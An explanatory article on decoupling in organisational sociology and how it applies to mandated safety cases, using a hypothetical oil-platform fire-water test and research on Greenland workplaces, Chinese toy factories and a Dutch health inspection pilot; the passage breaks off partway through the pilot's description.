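# Recoupling and means-ends decoupling in mandated safety cases

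## What are decoupling and safety cases?

In the sociology of organisations, decoupling means a lasting gap between an organisation's formal structure (its rules, departments, plans and stated goals) and what the organisation does or achieves. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It is mandated if a law, a regulator or a binding standard requires it before or during operation. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews how six British industries use safety cases: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways.

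A mandated safety case is a formal structure that an organisation must have whether or not its staff find it useful. The idea of decoupling comes from a sociological theory of such structures that dates from 1977.

### Why organisations keep structure and work apart

The theory of decoupling comes from John Meyer and Brian Rowan of Stanford University. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) starts from the question of why formal structure kept growing when organisations often didn't follow it. Researchers had repeatedly found that staff broke rules, managers left decisions unimplemented, and evaluation was often too vague to coordinate anything. Older theories, going back to Max Weber, held that bureaucracies spread because they coordinate complicated work well, but if that were the whole explanation, organisations should run more or less as their charts and manuals prescribe.

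Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy. Modern societies share beliefs about what a properly run organisation has, such as a personnel department, a research unit, up-to-date accounts and a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan called these beliefs rationalised myths. Such a belief may be true, but it is a myth in their sense because it presents a social purpose as a technical one, sets out the proper means of pursuing it, and is so widely accepted that people stop asking whether the means works. Laws, professional training, public opinion and the courts' idea of negligence sustain these beliefs.

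An organisation that adopts the expected structure gains support, money and better odds of survival, even if the structure does little for its output, and it avoids looking negligent. Meyer and Rowan use safety as one example. An employer needs safety rules, a safety department and No Smoking signs, "regardless of their enforcement", because without them it faces charges of negligence and, at the extreme, the state may close the building. Another of their examples is econometric forecasts. Perhaps nobody reads or believes the forecasts, but they reassure investors, and if the plan fails, the managers can use them to show that they decided prudently.

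The structure causes problems in daily work. Some of what the myths require adds cost without improving efficiency. For example, a bus company must run its required routes even when they have no passengers. General rules also fit particular cases badly, as when a compulsory curriculum does not suit the pupils in a class. And the myths come from different sources and contradict one another, so an organisation that adopts all of them ends up with several authorities claiming the right to make the same decision.

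Meyer and Rowan found fault with four responses to a structure that does not fit the work. An organisation can refuse the structure, but it then loses the support that came with it. It can follow the rules rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, who soon notice that it cannot deal with them. It can admit the poor fit, which destroys the legitimacy it wanted from the structure. Or it can promise reform, which concedes that the present arrangement is wrong.

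On this account, organisations tend to decouple instead, keeping their formal structure intact for outsiders to see while adapting the work to circumstances. Managers hand the work to professionals and do not watch it closely. They state goals vaguely or in terms of activity, so a hospital promises to treat patients and says less about curing them. Data on results are no longer visible. Staff settle practical problems among themselves, sometimes against the rules.

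Decoupling could not survive close inspection, so the last step of Meyer and Rowan's argument is that people inside and outside these organisations rely on a "logic of confidence and good faith". They assume that others are doing their jobs, overlook anomalies, and turn inspection into ceremony. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments willingly accept credentials at face value, because a relationship built on trust is more stable than one built on checking. This need not be fraud, since people who believe in their organisation often work hard behind the scenes to get good results. Meyer and Rowan declined to say whether decoupled organisations serve society worse than tightly run ones.

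Their paper sets out a theory in six propositions, with suggestions for testing them, and takes most of its examples from schools, hospitals and government. Meyer and Rowan placed organisations along a continuum by how easily outsiders can judge their output. The theory applies less where output is easy to judge, because efficiency then often decides success and structure stays close to the work. A customer or a government can inspect each car that leaves a factory and condemn a bad one, but cannot discredit a high school graduate so easily. Protection against rare disasters seems to belong near the schools' end of this continuum, because a plant that has not exploded this year may only have been lucky.

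### The audit society

Meyer and Rowan described organisations that avoided inspection, but by the 1990s inspection was widespread in Britain. Michael Power, in *The Audit Society* (1997), traced the spread of medical, teaching, environmental and many other audits to political demands for accountability and control, and argued that people expected more of audits than they could deliver. Organisations build records, indicators and internal controls for auditors to examine, and attention drifts towards whatever they record. Promoters of value-for-money auditing, for example, wanted public bodies to concentrate on outcomes and on whether policies worked. In practice it drew effort towards measurable outputs and cost, according to a summary of the research by LSE, the London university where Power works. Auditing therefore has real effects on Power's account, though they may be the wrong ones.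 His later paper, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), takes a milder view of the damage. It argues that record-keeping can displace an organisation's values, but can also make a value more visible and give it practical weight that it would otherwise lack.

### What a safety case contains

The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) gives the most widely used definition of a safety case in British defence. It requires an argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular application and environment. A helicopter may be safe for carrying passengers over land but unsafe for landing on a ship, so a safety case for one use does not cover the other.

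Safety engineers often break the reasoning in a safety case into claim, argument and evidence. *MASSC Issue 3*, the British manual of safety cases for military aircraft, illustrates this scheme with a worked example. Suppose the operator of a gas platform claims that a leak in the compressor room will not kill anybody in the living quarters. Its argument is that detectors will sense the gas and shut the supply valves before much can build up, and that if the gas ignites anyway, the wall between the compressors and the quarters will stand long enough for everyone to leave. Its evidence is test records for the detectors, closing times for the valves, a fire test on the wall and timings from evacuation drills.

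The argument contains the reasoning, and it can fail even when all the evidence is sound. If the evacuation route runs past the compressor room, the drill timings are irrelevant, even though they are accurate. Evidence can also count against a claim. The Ministry of Defence calls this counter-evidence. An example would be a maintenance log showing that a valve had stuck twice, and anyone writing an honest safety case would have to address it.

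A safety case is the whole safety argument together with everything that supports it, and the evidence may sit in many different files. The safety case report, which people often call the "safety case", is the document the regulator receives, and it summarises the case at a given moment. Under ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the procedure that British defence projects follow, project teams begin the case at the concept stage, when the requirements are still being set, and develop it through design, manufacture and service. They issue several reports, including one before users try the equipment and another before it enters service. A team that starts writing only when a report is due has misunderstood the purpose of the case, because by then the analysis can no longer influence the design.

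Much of the evidence in a safety case is about people and routines. A safety management system is the set of documented processes by which an organisation identifies hazards, controls them and checks the controls. It sets out who answers for which risk, how staff record hazards, how they handle changes to the design and when auditors visit. The safety case depends on this system, since a valve test in March is evidence about June only if somebody has maintained the valve in between. ASEMS Online's list of minimum contents includes evidence that the organisation has implemented its safety management system as defined, that the safety requirements are valid, and that the assessment suits the equipment and the level of risk. An organisation could fully satisfy the first of these demands and still fail the other two.

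### How safe is safe enough

No platform or aircraft is free of risk, so "acceptably safe" needs a threshold. Britain uses ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a new valve would cost £1.2 million and prevent harm valued at £1 million. The valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the operator would normally have to fit it because its cost is not grossly more than its benefit.

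How strictly the test applies depends on the size of the risk, a distinction the Ministry of Defence draws from guidance by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. If a risk is intolerable, the organisation must reduce it whatever the cost. If it is broadly acceptable, following current codes, standards and good practice can be enough. For risks between these two levels, the organisation weighs cost against benefit.

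Numerical cost-benefit analysis has proved less useful than it looks. In *Explaining "Safety Case"*, Andrew Hopkins (2012) recounts that the British regulator championed it when offshore safety cases first came in, but later moved towards good industry practice as the usual way to demonstrate ALARP. Courts also look to good practice, but following it does not guarantee that a risk is ALARP, because a safer method may have been reasonably practicable even if nobody in the industry was using it. What counts as ALARP therefore varies between facilities and changes as technology improves, and someone has to judge it. In British defence, a contractor can supply the analysis, but only an "accountable person", someone with the authority to take executive decisions about safety, may declare the risk ALARP.

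### Who writes the case and who accepts it

The organisation that creates or runs the hazard writes the case, often with help from contractors. The reasoning is that the people who operate a plant know it best and ought to think through its dangers themselves. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, held that a safety case should assure the operator first and satisfy the regulator second. Independent assessors then typically examine and challenge the argument, as Sujan and colleagues describe, before a regulator accepts or rejects the case. In the kind of regime Hopkins describes, acceptance is in effect a licence to operate.

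Hopkins treats the document as only one part of a safety case regime. He argues that the law must also require a systematic way of managing hazards, give the workforce a voice, and place a general duty on the operator to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The regime also needs a competent, independent and well-resourced regulator, whose staff can argue with company engineers as equals and later visit the site to check whether the controls in the case are working. Without that expertise, he warns, acceptance of a safety case becomes a rubber stamp. The "outsiders" who approve safety cases vary in how independent they are. In defence, some of the approving bodies are part of the ministry that buys and operates the equipment.

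Safety cases are a form of goal-setting regulation, in which the regulator states the result it wants and the firm must show that its own methods achieve it. Under prescriptive regulation, by contrast, the government writes detailed technical rules and inspectors check that firms obey them. Sujan and colleagues report the usual complaints that prescription encourages bureaucratic safety management in which firms may not understand their own risks, and that it can hold back industries whose technology changes quickly.

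A dispute at BP's Texas City refinery shows why the difference matters. In 2009, after an earlier disaster there, the American workplace safety agency proposed $87 million in new fines, partly because the existing relief valves did not meet a performance standard published by the American Petroleum Institute. BP replied that the standard was a recommended practice that no rule made compulsory, and that most refineries in the country did not comply with it either. Hopkins points out that this defence would have had little force under a general duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. A court would have had to decide whether BP had done what it reasonably could about the valves.

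Safety case regimes differ from prescriptive ones in emphasis, since they still include some prescription. An operator has to name the technical standards it will follow, the regulator can then hold it to them, and governments still issue fixed rules on matters such as which incidents a firm must report. Goal-setting also doesn't eliminate bureaucracy by itself. Sujan and colleagues note that critics have blamed safety cases for the same "tick-box" habits once blamed on prescription, and that firms inexperienced with the method can produce overly complex, unfocused cases, chiefly to satisfy the regulator.

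Meyer and Rowan expected outsiders to take an organisation's formal structures on trust. A mandated safety case is different because the law requires someone to read it, question it and, if necessary, reject it. This scrutiny might force the organisation to do what it had only written down, a change that later theorists call recoupling. Or the organisation might carry out every procedure in the case without reducing the danger, which they call means-ends decoupling.

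## How can a procedure be followed and still miss its purpose?

For thirty-five years, research on Meyer and Rowan's idea dealt mostly with policies that organisations adopted but did not carry out. Bromley and Powell (2012) reviewed that research in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* and called this gap policy-practice decoupling. They argued that it had hidden a second gap, means-ends decoupling, which had become more common and had worse consequences.

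A policy is decoupled in this second sense when it fails to serve a goal, but researchers differ on which goal counts. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, measure a policy against the organisation's core goals, so a well-run recycling scheme counts as decoupled if it does little for the firm's main business. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, measures a policy against the goals its designers intended, so the same scheme is coupled as long as it achieves its recycling goals. Wijen's standard suits safety cases better because they are expected to make the platform safer, not to raise oil output. "Means-ends decoupling" here therefore always means that a policy fails to achieve its own stated goal.

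### When each gap appears

According to Bromley and colleagues, a gap between policy and practice opens when an organisation lacks the will or the capacity to act on a policy. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) reviews 60 articles on decoupling and lists a lack of monitoring, evaluation and sanctions among the typical conditions for such a gap. *Decoupling between policy and practice through the lens of sensemaking and sensegiving* (Austen and Kapias, 2016), citing Bromley and Powell, adds that the gap is more common where it suits powerful leaders. Compulsion does not reliably prevent the gap. Bromley and colleagues cite research on the worldwide spread of stock exchanges, which found decoupling more likely where coercion had driven the spread.

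Means-ends decoupling occurs where outsiders look closely at what organisations do. Bromley and Powell saw growing pressure on organisations to follow their written policies, on subjects from environmental protection to staff morale. Austen and Kapias quote three reasons the pair gave why policies now affect daily work: organisations put more emphasis on carrying policies out, they choose policies partly because they can implement and measure them, and the outside pressures that produce a policy may be changing practices whether or not anybody implements it.

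The second reason is the troubling one for safety. If a manager picks tests because they are easy to perform and record, completion rates will almost always be high, so they aren't evidence that the tests address the worst hazards. The third makes the subject harder to study, because when a platform becomes safer after its operator writes a safety case, something else may have caused the improvement.

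The two gaps also differ in the resources they consume. An organisation that ignores its own policy gains legitimacy with few resources, as Jabbouri and colleagues point out, while one that faithfully carries out an ineffective policy does all the work and gets little back. Drawing on a review of other people's research, Bromley and Powell predicted that organisations of the second kind would grow more complex inside, reform themselves perpetually and divert resources from their core goals, because they try to monitor activities whose link to results is unclear. The added complexity includes the audit committees and compliance officers whose job is to deal with inspectors, which Michael Power had already noticed in the 1990s. Reform might well become perpetual because, if no result can confirm that the last procedure worked, there is always a case for rewriting it.

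A study of American charities offers some evidence on how a single requirement can produce both gaps. Bromley and colleagues interviewed the leaders of 200 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area about strategic planning. Funders often made a plan a condition of their money, much as a regulator may make a safety case a condition of operating. Ninety-three of the charities had a plan or were writing their first. Some leaders came to believe fervently in planning, others failed to put their plans into practice, and in a further group planning became routine but didn't fit the charity's existing priorities. About half of these charities had budgets under $200,000 a year, so the comparison with an oil company is loose, but the study does show that an outsider learns little from the fact that a plan exists.

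### From goals to outcomes

Bromley and Powell's model has two links, policy to practice and means to ends, which are too few to locate a fault in a safety system. In *De- and Recoupling and Public Regulation*, de Bree and Stoopendaal (2018) object that the model starts from a formal policy and leaves out the step at which somebody turns a goal into planned actions. They also object that it ends with the intended outcome, although the outcome patients and staff actually get is what matters. In their own four-link chain, an organisation sets goals, designs a management system to reach them, puts the system into practice, and obtains a real outcome. If a home for elderly people aims for fewer than 40 falls a month and records 35, the real outcome is 35 falls.

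This allows three gaps, and de Bree and Stoopendaal found examples of each during an inspection pilot in Dutch healthcare. The first is between the goals and the system. An organisation caring for disabled people had committed to controlling risks, but its risk analysis did not cover sexual abuse. The second is between the system and the practice. One hospital had about 1,100 protocols but no routine for making sure that nurses could find them.

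The example given for the last gap, between practice and outcome, is a mental-health organisation that impressed inspectors with its treatment but struggled to find patterns in its suicides, and had formally investigated only 15 of the many incidents that staff reported. This is the least convincing of the examples, because too few investigations could equally be a fault in the system or in how staff carried it out.

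De Bree and Stoopendaal equate means-ends decoupling with the gap between practice and outcome. The failure appears there, but it often begins earlier, when the goals are turned into a system. If staff faithfully follow a procedure that could never have worked, whoever designed it made the mistake at that earlier stage. The staff who carry it out are the first people who can notice the mistake.

### The fire-water test

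Suppose an oil platform has a fire-water system that pumps seawater through pipes to nozzles above the compressors. In the safety case, the operator claims that the nozzles will soak the area if gas ignites. To support this claim, the safety management system requires a monthly test in which a technician starts the pump, checks that it runs and signs a form. Over the years, salt and rust have blocked the nozzles, which the test does not check.

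| Situation | Does the crew do the written test? | Does the test show whether water reaches the compressors? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The technician signs the form each month but never starts the pump | No | No | Policy-practice decoupling |
| B. The technician starts the pump each month and signs truthfully, while the nozzles stay blocked | Yes | No | Means-ends decoupling |
| C. An inspector catches the operator in A, which then begins doing the test in B | Yes, from now on | No | Recoupling of policy and practice, leaving means-ends decoupling |
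| D. The operator changes the test to measure the water that comes out, and replaces the nozzles | Yes | Yes | Recoupling of means and ends |

In A the written test is already inadequate, but this has no effect while nobody performs it. C is how an operator gets from A to B. The inspector's work is useful, because the forms are now true and the crew will discover a failed pump. But if the compressors catch fire that night, the fire will do as much damage as it would have before the inspection.

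In C, the inspector carried out an adherence review, which checks whether the operator does what its safety document commits it to. Only an adequacy review, which checks whether doing those things would control the risk, could have led from C to D. Anyone can compare a signed form with the pump's running-hours meter, but an inspector needs some engineering knowledge to ask what happens to the water after the pump.

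D also has two parts, and the operator needs both. The new nozzles would put out fires for a few years but then clog again, and the operator would not notice without a new test. The new test alone would correctly show each month that the fire-water system does not work, but the operator would still need new nozzles to fix it.

The classification is also a matter of degree. If salt had blocked one nozzle in twenty, a running pump would still soak most of the area. The monthly test would then contribute a good deal to the goal, and it would be wrong to call B decoupled.

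### The safety case as document and as commitment

So far, we have treated the safety case as the source of the crew's rules, but the law also requires the operator to produce it. The crew's rules and this legal requirement can each be broken, or followed without achieving their purpose.

For the safety case as a document, the policy is the legal duty to have one, the practice is writing and updating it, and the goal is a safer platform. An operator decouples policy from practice if it fails to revise its case when required after a major change to the plant. It decouples means from ends if it revises the case on time and satisfies the regulator but changes nothing that affects the danger.

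In its other role, the safety case is the policy. It commits the operator to a monthly fire-water test, and the practice is what the technician actually does in the test. The stated goal, to control a fire around the compressors, is also narrower. Situations A and B belong at this level.

The same facts can be classified differently depending on the level of analysis. In A, the technician never does the test, so at the level of commitments the gap is between policy and practice. But the operator has also written a safety case, submitted it and had it accepted, as the law requires, and the platform is no safer for it. At the level of the document, this is means-ends decoupling. A researcher who counts accepted safety cases and compares accident rates would see only the means-ends decoupling and would want to change the law. A researcher on the platform would instead see the gap between policy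 and practice and would want the technician to start the pump. If the law also requires operators to follow their safety cases, as a sensible law would, then A is a plain breach of it and the two descriptions differ less.

### Why stricter rules can lower achievement

The inspector in C happened to leave the platform with a useless test, but Wijen gives a reason to expect something similar in a whole class of fields, which he calls opaque. A field is opaque when it is hard to observe practices, link them to outcomes or measure the outcomes. Wijen traces opacity to three sources. The first is causal complexity, where many causes interact and people can't tell which action produced which result. The second is practice multiplicity, where organisations in different settings do the same job in different ways and a newcomer can't tell whom to copy. The third is behavioural invisibility, where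 some conduct is out of sight, especially in remote places.

People who want organisations to comply with a standard in an opaque field have to overcome ignorance, inattention and the temptation to cheat. Wijen argues that they need concrete, uniform rules, so that everyone knows what to do. They also need to reward organisations for joining, monitor them and penalise those that don't comply, and to spread "best practices" that adopters can copy and auditors can recognise. The more opaque the field, the less likely organisations are to comply in substance without these measures.

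The same measures can defeat the standard's purpose. A rule that covers one visible part of a complex problem may move the harm elsewhere. Wijen's main example is fair-trade certification, which bans child labour. Critics reported that many small farmers saw a risk that enforcing the ban would reduce a family's income and, with it, the children's chances of going to school. The critics also found that requiring farmers to join cooperatives had worsened their exploitation by established cocoa bosses. Uniform rules fit varied places badly, and conditions change, as when fish migrate out of the waters a quota covers. Strict rules also take away adopters' discretion to choose among different means that might achieve the same end.

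On the platform, this would happen if a regulator ordered every operator to log a monthly pump start and fined them for blank entries. Operators would fill in the logs, but on an installation with a reliable pump and rusting nozzles, the technician would spend the time on the pump, and the form would have nowhere to record a weak spray.

Wijen argues that an organisation can suffer from both gaps, and that measures that close the gap between policy and practice may widen the gap between means and ends. He builds the argument from earlier research and illustrates it with voluntary sustainability standards, but does not test it. The evidence on these standards is mixed, with some studies finding benefits and others finding small benefits, none, or worse performance. Opacity may explain the mixed findings, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because failure to achieve outcomes is hard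 to demonstrate when the outcomes are hard to measure.

Wijen suggests that designers can reduce the conflict if they consider the whole system when writing the key rules, encourage adopters to adopt the goal as their own, and allow special arrangements for particular settings. A safety case regime already largely resembles this, since each operator writes commitments for its own plant. If Wijen is right, an inspector then finds different commitments on every platform and has more trouble checking them. A standard template would make checking easier but would bring back some of the rigidity the regime was meant to avoid.

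### Why people keep doing it

A procedure can survive even after the people carrying it out notice that it is useless. Dick (2015), in *From Rational Myth to Self-Fulfilling Prophecy?*, examined one such case in the British police service, which allowed officers to work part time. The official purpose was to retain the skills and experience of officers who might otherwise leave, most of them women. The units that had to accommodate part-timers saw few benefits and thought the arrangement interfered with their operational goals, but confidence in the policy held up.

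Dick explains this with the sociologist Robert Merton's distinction between a policy's manifest function, which is its official purpose, and its latent function, which is an unannounced effect. The latent function of the part-time policy was to make managers answerable for how they treated requests, so they were unwilling to refuse them. The official purpose then helped them tolerate the inefficiency, a process Dick calls "institutional satisficing". Managers also cited the retention of skills to justify controversial ways of fitting part-timers into front-line roles, and in doing so they sometimes made the policy serve its purpose after all. Dick calls this closing of the gap between means and ends serendipitous recoupling.

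A signed pump test could have a latent function of the same kind. It makes a named person responsible and gives the platform's manager a record to show an inquiry. An engineer who proposed scrapping the test as useless would also be proposing to remove that protection, and colleagues might respond by insisting that the test was useful. Dick studied one policy in one service and described its costs as the people there saw them, so only the mechanism can be compared. But the mechanism doesn't require fraud or stupidity, which makes it more plausible as an account of competent organisations.

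### Do the two gaps belong together?

In *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) replied to Wijen that he and Bromley and Powell had given one name to two unrelated things. Policy-practice decoupling, they argue, comes from a social-constructionist tradition, which studies how people jointly create the meanings they then take for granted. The important question in that tradition is how an organisation keeps its legitimacy. Means-ends decoupling concerns effectiveness, a technical matter, and comes from a functionalist tradition that treats goals and results as facts a researcher can measure. A constructionist cannot properly state the means-ends problem, because on that view ends are "moving targets" that people often choose to suit the means they already have.

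They add that Wijen's trade-off is static. When a company publicly promises to close the gap between its words and its conduct, others may hold it to the promise, and talk that began as show can change what the company does. Decoupling may then be temporary, and may even help a policy become effective.

In reply, Wijen (2015), in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, cited the founding text, in which Meyer and Rowan wrote of myths that present formal structures as "rational means to the attainment of desirable ends". Policy-practice decoupling can also be read in a functionalist way, since it describes people failing to follow rules that somebody else thought effective. Wijen finds that Haack and Schoeneborn never demonstrate the incompatibility they assert. He concedes that symbolic adoption may become real over time and that repeated contact may bring the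 parties' interpretations closer. But he doubts that these interpretations will ever fully converge, because opaque fields allow too many readings of the same arrangement. The parties also have different interests that discussion will not remove, as when a firm loses money by preventing pollution.

Wijen has the stronger textual argument. Bromley and colleagues quote another passage from the same founding paper, in which Meyer and Rowan describe decisions that often go unimplemented "or if implemented have uncertain consequences", and that sentence describes both gaps. The substantive objection is stronger in some fields than in others. People disagree about what fair trade is for, so whether a standard has achieved its purpose depends partly on whom one asks. The objection has less force when the question is whether water comes out of a nozzle, because the answer doesn't depend on whom one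 asks.

Moving targets are a real danger even on the platform. An operator that finds the nozzles blocked could rewrite the stated goal of the monthly test from "water reaches the compressors" to "the fire pump is available". The paperwork would then show no gap, even though the nozzles were still blocked. An operator could redefine "acceptably safe" in the same way. Anyone who alleges means-ends decoupling therefore has to establish the goal first, from the law or from the original claim in the safety case, and reject later revisions that merely describe what the procedure already does.

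Haack and Schoeneborn are also right that an explanation of one gap does not automatically explain the other. An organisation may leave a policy on paper to please outsiders with little effort, or carry out an ineffective one because nobody understands the causes of harm. That is a good reason to keep the labels separate, but both questions should still be asked of the same organisation, and the fire-water example needs both. Jabbouri and colleagues found that research on decoupling had mostly studied sustainability and social-responsibility standards, so there is less evidence for applying it to industrial safety.

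### Half-done procedures

*Lost in Translation*, by Voxted, Kappel and Hasle, is one of the few studies to apply these ideas to workplace safety, though it does not fit the definition neatly. The researchers conducted 88 interviews with 114 people at four large companies in Greenland, in production, construction, retail and transport. Greenland's workplace safety law largely copies Denmark's. All four chief executives said a safe workplace was a high priority, but none chaired or joined the safety committee, and they rarely checked whether local sites had carried out the policy.

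The researchers found much activity that had no effect. Companies must conduct a workplace assessment at least every three years, and one safety representative remembered filling it in but could not name anything that came of it. A manager described a safety committee that met without an agenda. In another company, a middle manager described an impressive safety organisation but, when asked how often it met, said it never did. A factory under pressure to raise production did not hold the four safety meetings due each year because nobody had time.

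Voxted and colleagues place policy-practice decoupling mainly among top managers and means-ends decoupling mainly at the workplace. They treat a policy that staff carry out in weakened form as means-ends decoupling, and discuss the missing safety meetings under that heading. Under the definition used here, that is a mistake. A meeting that never happens is situation A, a policy that nobody carried out, regardless of where in the hierarchy the failure occurred.

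The assessments are harder to classify because the answer depends on how much one counts as "the policy". If the duty is to complete a form every three years, the companies did their duty and it achieved nothing, which is B. If the duty is to assess the workplace and act on the findings, they did half of it, which is closer to A. A useful test is whether the workplace would have been safer if staff had carried out the whole procedure properly. If so, the shortfall lies between policy and practice, whereas means-ends decoupling covers cases where even conscientious staff would have achieved little. By this test the committee without an agenda probably belongs with A as well, since a well-run meeting might have got something repaired.

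The choice of definition affects what a regulator should do. More enforcement would help with meetings that nobody holds, but not with a procedure that is useless when followed. Counting every half-done duty as means-ends decoupling would also prejudge any comparison of the two patterns, because half-done duties are so common. These differences matter even though Voxted and colleagues could fairly answer that a worker breathing bad air doesn't care which gap is responsible, and that empty activity is recognisable and has its own causes, such as vague instructions and staff shortages.

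In one incident in the study, a middle manager wanted money for better ventilation and hoped workers would rate it as poor in the assessment. Everyone agreed that the ventilation was a problem, but the question had been mistranslated into Greenlandic, and the completed forms showed no complaint. The researchers call this an error, and use "decoupling" only when the company accepts such ambiguities and carries on. That seems right, since a company that corrects a mistake at the next assessment hasn't accepted it.

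### Bad luck and displaced goals

A good procedure can also fail through bad luck. Suppose a platform with clean nozzles and a proper flow test still gets no water to 1 fire in 50, because an explosion occasionally cuts the pipe. Without the test and upkeep, it would get no water to 1 fire in 2. In the unlucky fire, the compressors burn even though every procedure was followed. But those procedures cut the chance of failure from 50 per cent to 2 per cent, so means and ends were tightly coupled. Coupling depends on how much a procedure changes the odds. You can seldom judge that from a single fire, and the operator in B may go thirty years without one.

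Goal displacement is different because it concerns what people aim for. De Bree and Stoopendaal warn that when a goal such as patient safety is vague, the numbers used to represent it can become goals in themselves. For example, the home that wanted fewer than 40 falls a month could meet that target by keeping its residents in their chairs.

Displacement often leads to means-ends decoupling, but either can occur alone. The technician in B may care very much about fire and not know that the nozzles are blocked. Nobody has forgotten the goal, but the test is still useless. In D, a manager may care only about a perfect score on the flow test, which does no harm while the test measures water at every nozzle. Problems start when somebody realises that the score would be easier to maintain if they measured only the nozzle nearest the pump.

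## How does outside pressure turn a paper structure into real practice?

In the fire-water example, a single inspection was enough to make the operator carry out its written test. The few field studies of real organisations describe slower and messier changes. De Bree and Stoopendaal's 2018 literature review found that only a handful of scholars had studied recoupling, and mostly how the gap between policy and practice closes. "Recoupling" on its own therefore means the closing of that gap.

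### People who take the structure seriously

A new manager can start turning a paper policy into real practice. A 2010 study by the sociologist Tim Hallett describes an American school where accountability policy had little effect on teachers' work until a new principal began to enforce it. *Revisiting Supplier Compliance with MNC Codes of Conduct* (Egels-Zandén, 2014) links the change to growing outside demands for accountability, and de Bree and Stoopendaal mention pressure on the principal from the local school council. The principal could apply that pressure to teachers every day, which no outside body could have done. The policy took effect, and the school went through a period of turmoil. Meyer and Rowan's theory gives a reason to expect some turmoil, because if staff use the gap between policy and practice to adapt their work to circumstances, closing it takes that freedom away.

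András Tilcsik, studying a government agency in the same year, found that recruitment can bring policy and practice together. De Bree and Stoopendaal summarise the process in five steps. The organisation adopts a policy for show. It then hires people with the skills to carry the policy out, such as quality managers or compliance officers. The newcomers spread their own idea of how a rational organisation works. That idea eventually becomes dominant, which removes the reason for keeping policy and practice apart, and the two come together.

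An oil company that wants a safety management system only to please the regulator still has to employ an engineer who can write one, and that engineer will probably want the system to work. But the engineer may lose the argument or resign, and a study of one agency cannot show how often that happens.

Outside enforcement can give organizations a reason to hire specialists who put formal policies into practice. Egels-Zandén cites research by Kelly and Dobbin on American employers, who at first responded to antidiscrimination law with symbolic measures. When federal enforcement became stronger, the employers hired specialists, who over time brought practice into line with the formal structure.

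Even coaching workers to lie to auditors can have this effect. Bartley and Zhang, whose work Egels-Zandén also reports, studied a Chinese toy factory where managers did this. The owner told them, "It becomes real if a company fakes [it for] a long time". According to the owner, the coaching made workers more aware of their rights, and they began to ask for better conditions.

### Four toy factories, five years apart

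Egels-Zandén's own study measured the gap twice. Swedish toy retailers had codes of conduct that set standards for how their suppliers in Guangdong, in southern China, treated workers. In 2004, local interviewers questioned over 100 workers from nine factories, meeting them off-site without warning the managers and promising them anonymity. In 2009, a second team questioned over 100 workers from four of the nine factories. Both teams asked about eight standards that appeared in both the retailers' codes and Chinese labour law.

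| Standard | Factories complying in 2004 | Factories complying in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on working hours | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| At most six working days a week | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Legal minimum wage | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Extra pay for overtime | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Health and safety training | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| No workers under 16 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Copy of the employment contract | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
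| Accident and pension insurance | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Working hours fell somewhat, which the first row does not show. In the 2004 peak season, when factories produce for Christmas, working weeks of 80 to 100 hours were common. In 2009 the longest week was 76 hours at one factory and about 63 to 66 at the other three.

Cheating declined but did not disappear. Three of the four factories had coached workers and paid them for "correct" answers in 2004, and one still did in 2009. A factory that had not deceived auditors in 2004 was forging time cards by 2009 to hide overtime. Another no longer coached workers or hid some of them during audits, but it had begun letting them take work home at night for piece rates.

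Egels-Zandén attributes much of the improvement to the buyers. Top Toy, the largest of the Swedish retailers, doubled the number of people who audited its suppliers. The toy industry also set up a certification programme, ICTI CARE, in 2004, and all four factories had passed its audits by 2009. Since many large retailers had promised to buy only from factories in the programme, a factory could not easily escape by finding a laxer customer. Auditors had also come to expect forged records, and buyers often punished deception more severely than a breach of the code, so a factory manager with an overtime problem had a reason to admit it.

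The buyers' own conduct helps explain why the limits on hours still failed. Factory managers complained that retailers changed delivery dates and order sizes, fined them for late deliveries and forced prices down. The certification programme covered workers' rights but not prices or delivery times, so a factory could lose money by obeying the limit on hours.

Some of the improvement had little to do with codes of conduct. China tightened its labour law in these years, especially on contracts, and Guangdong was running short of workers. At one factory with 700 employees, workers said about ten people left every day. Turnover that high gives an employer a good reason to pay properly, regardless of audits. Egels-Zandén calls this "accidental" recoupling. The study had no comparison group of factories without codes, so it cannot show how much of the change the audits caused.

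The four factories were also unusual. The retailers had picked the original nine as their best suppliers, and the follow-up could include only factories that still supplied at least one of them, which may have favoured those that improved. Locke and colleagues, whom Egels-Zandén cites, found worse results in Nike's internal ratings of 800 factories: almost half did not improve over time, 36 per cent got worse and only about 20 per cent got better. Those ratings came from Nike's own audits, which are easier to fool than interviews outside the gate.

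### The Dutch inspectorate's pilot

The Dutch health inspectorate tried a gentler approach in the pilot from which de Bree and Stoopendaal drew their examples of gaps. In 2011 it began testing whether inspectors could do more good by examining how an organisation manages itself than by checking its results against indicators. The method, called system-based regulation, came from the chemical industry. Two general hospitals, two mental-health organisations, one elderly-care organisation and one disability-care organisation volunteered.

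An inspection team spent one day at each organisation and rated its management system on a four-level scale of maturity and effectiveness. The inspectors did not threaten penalties, and the organisation could comment on a draft report before the inspectorate finished it. After three visits, the project group revised its method and used the new version for the other three.

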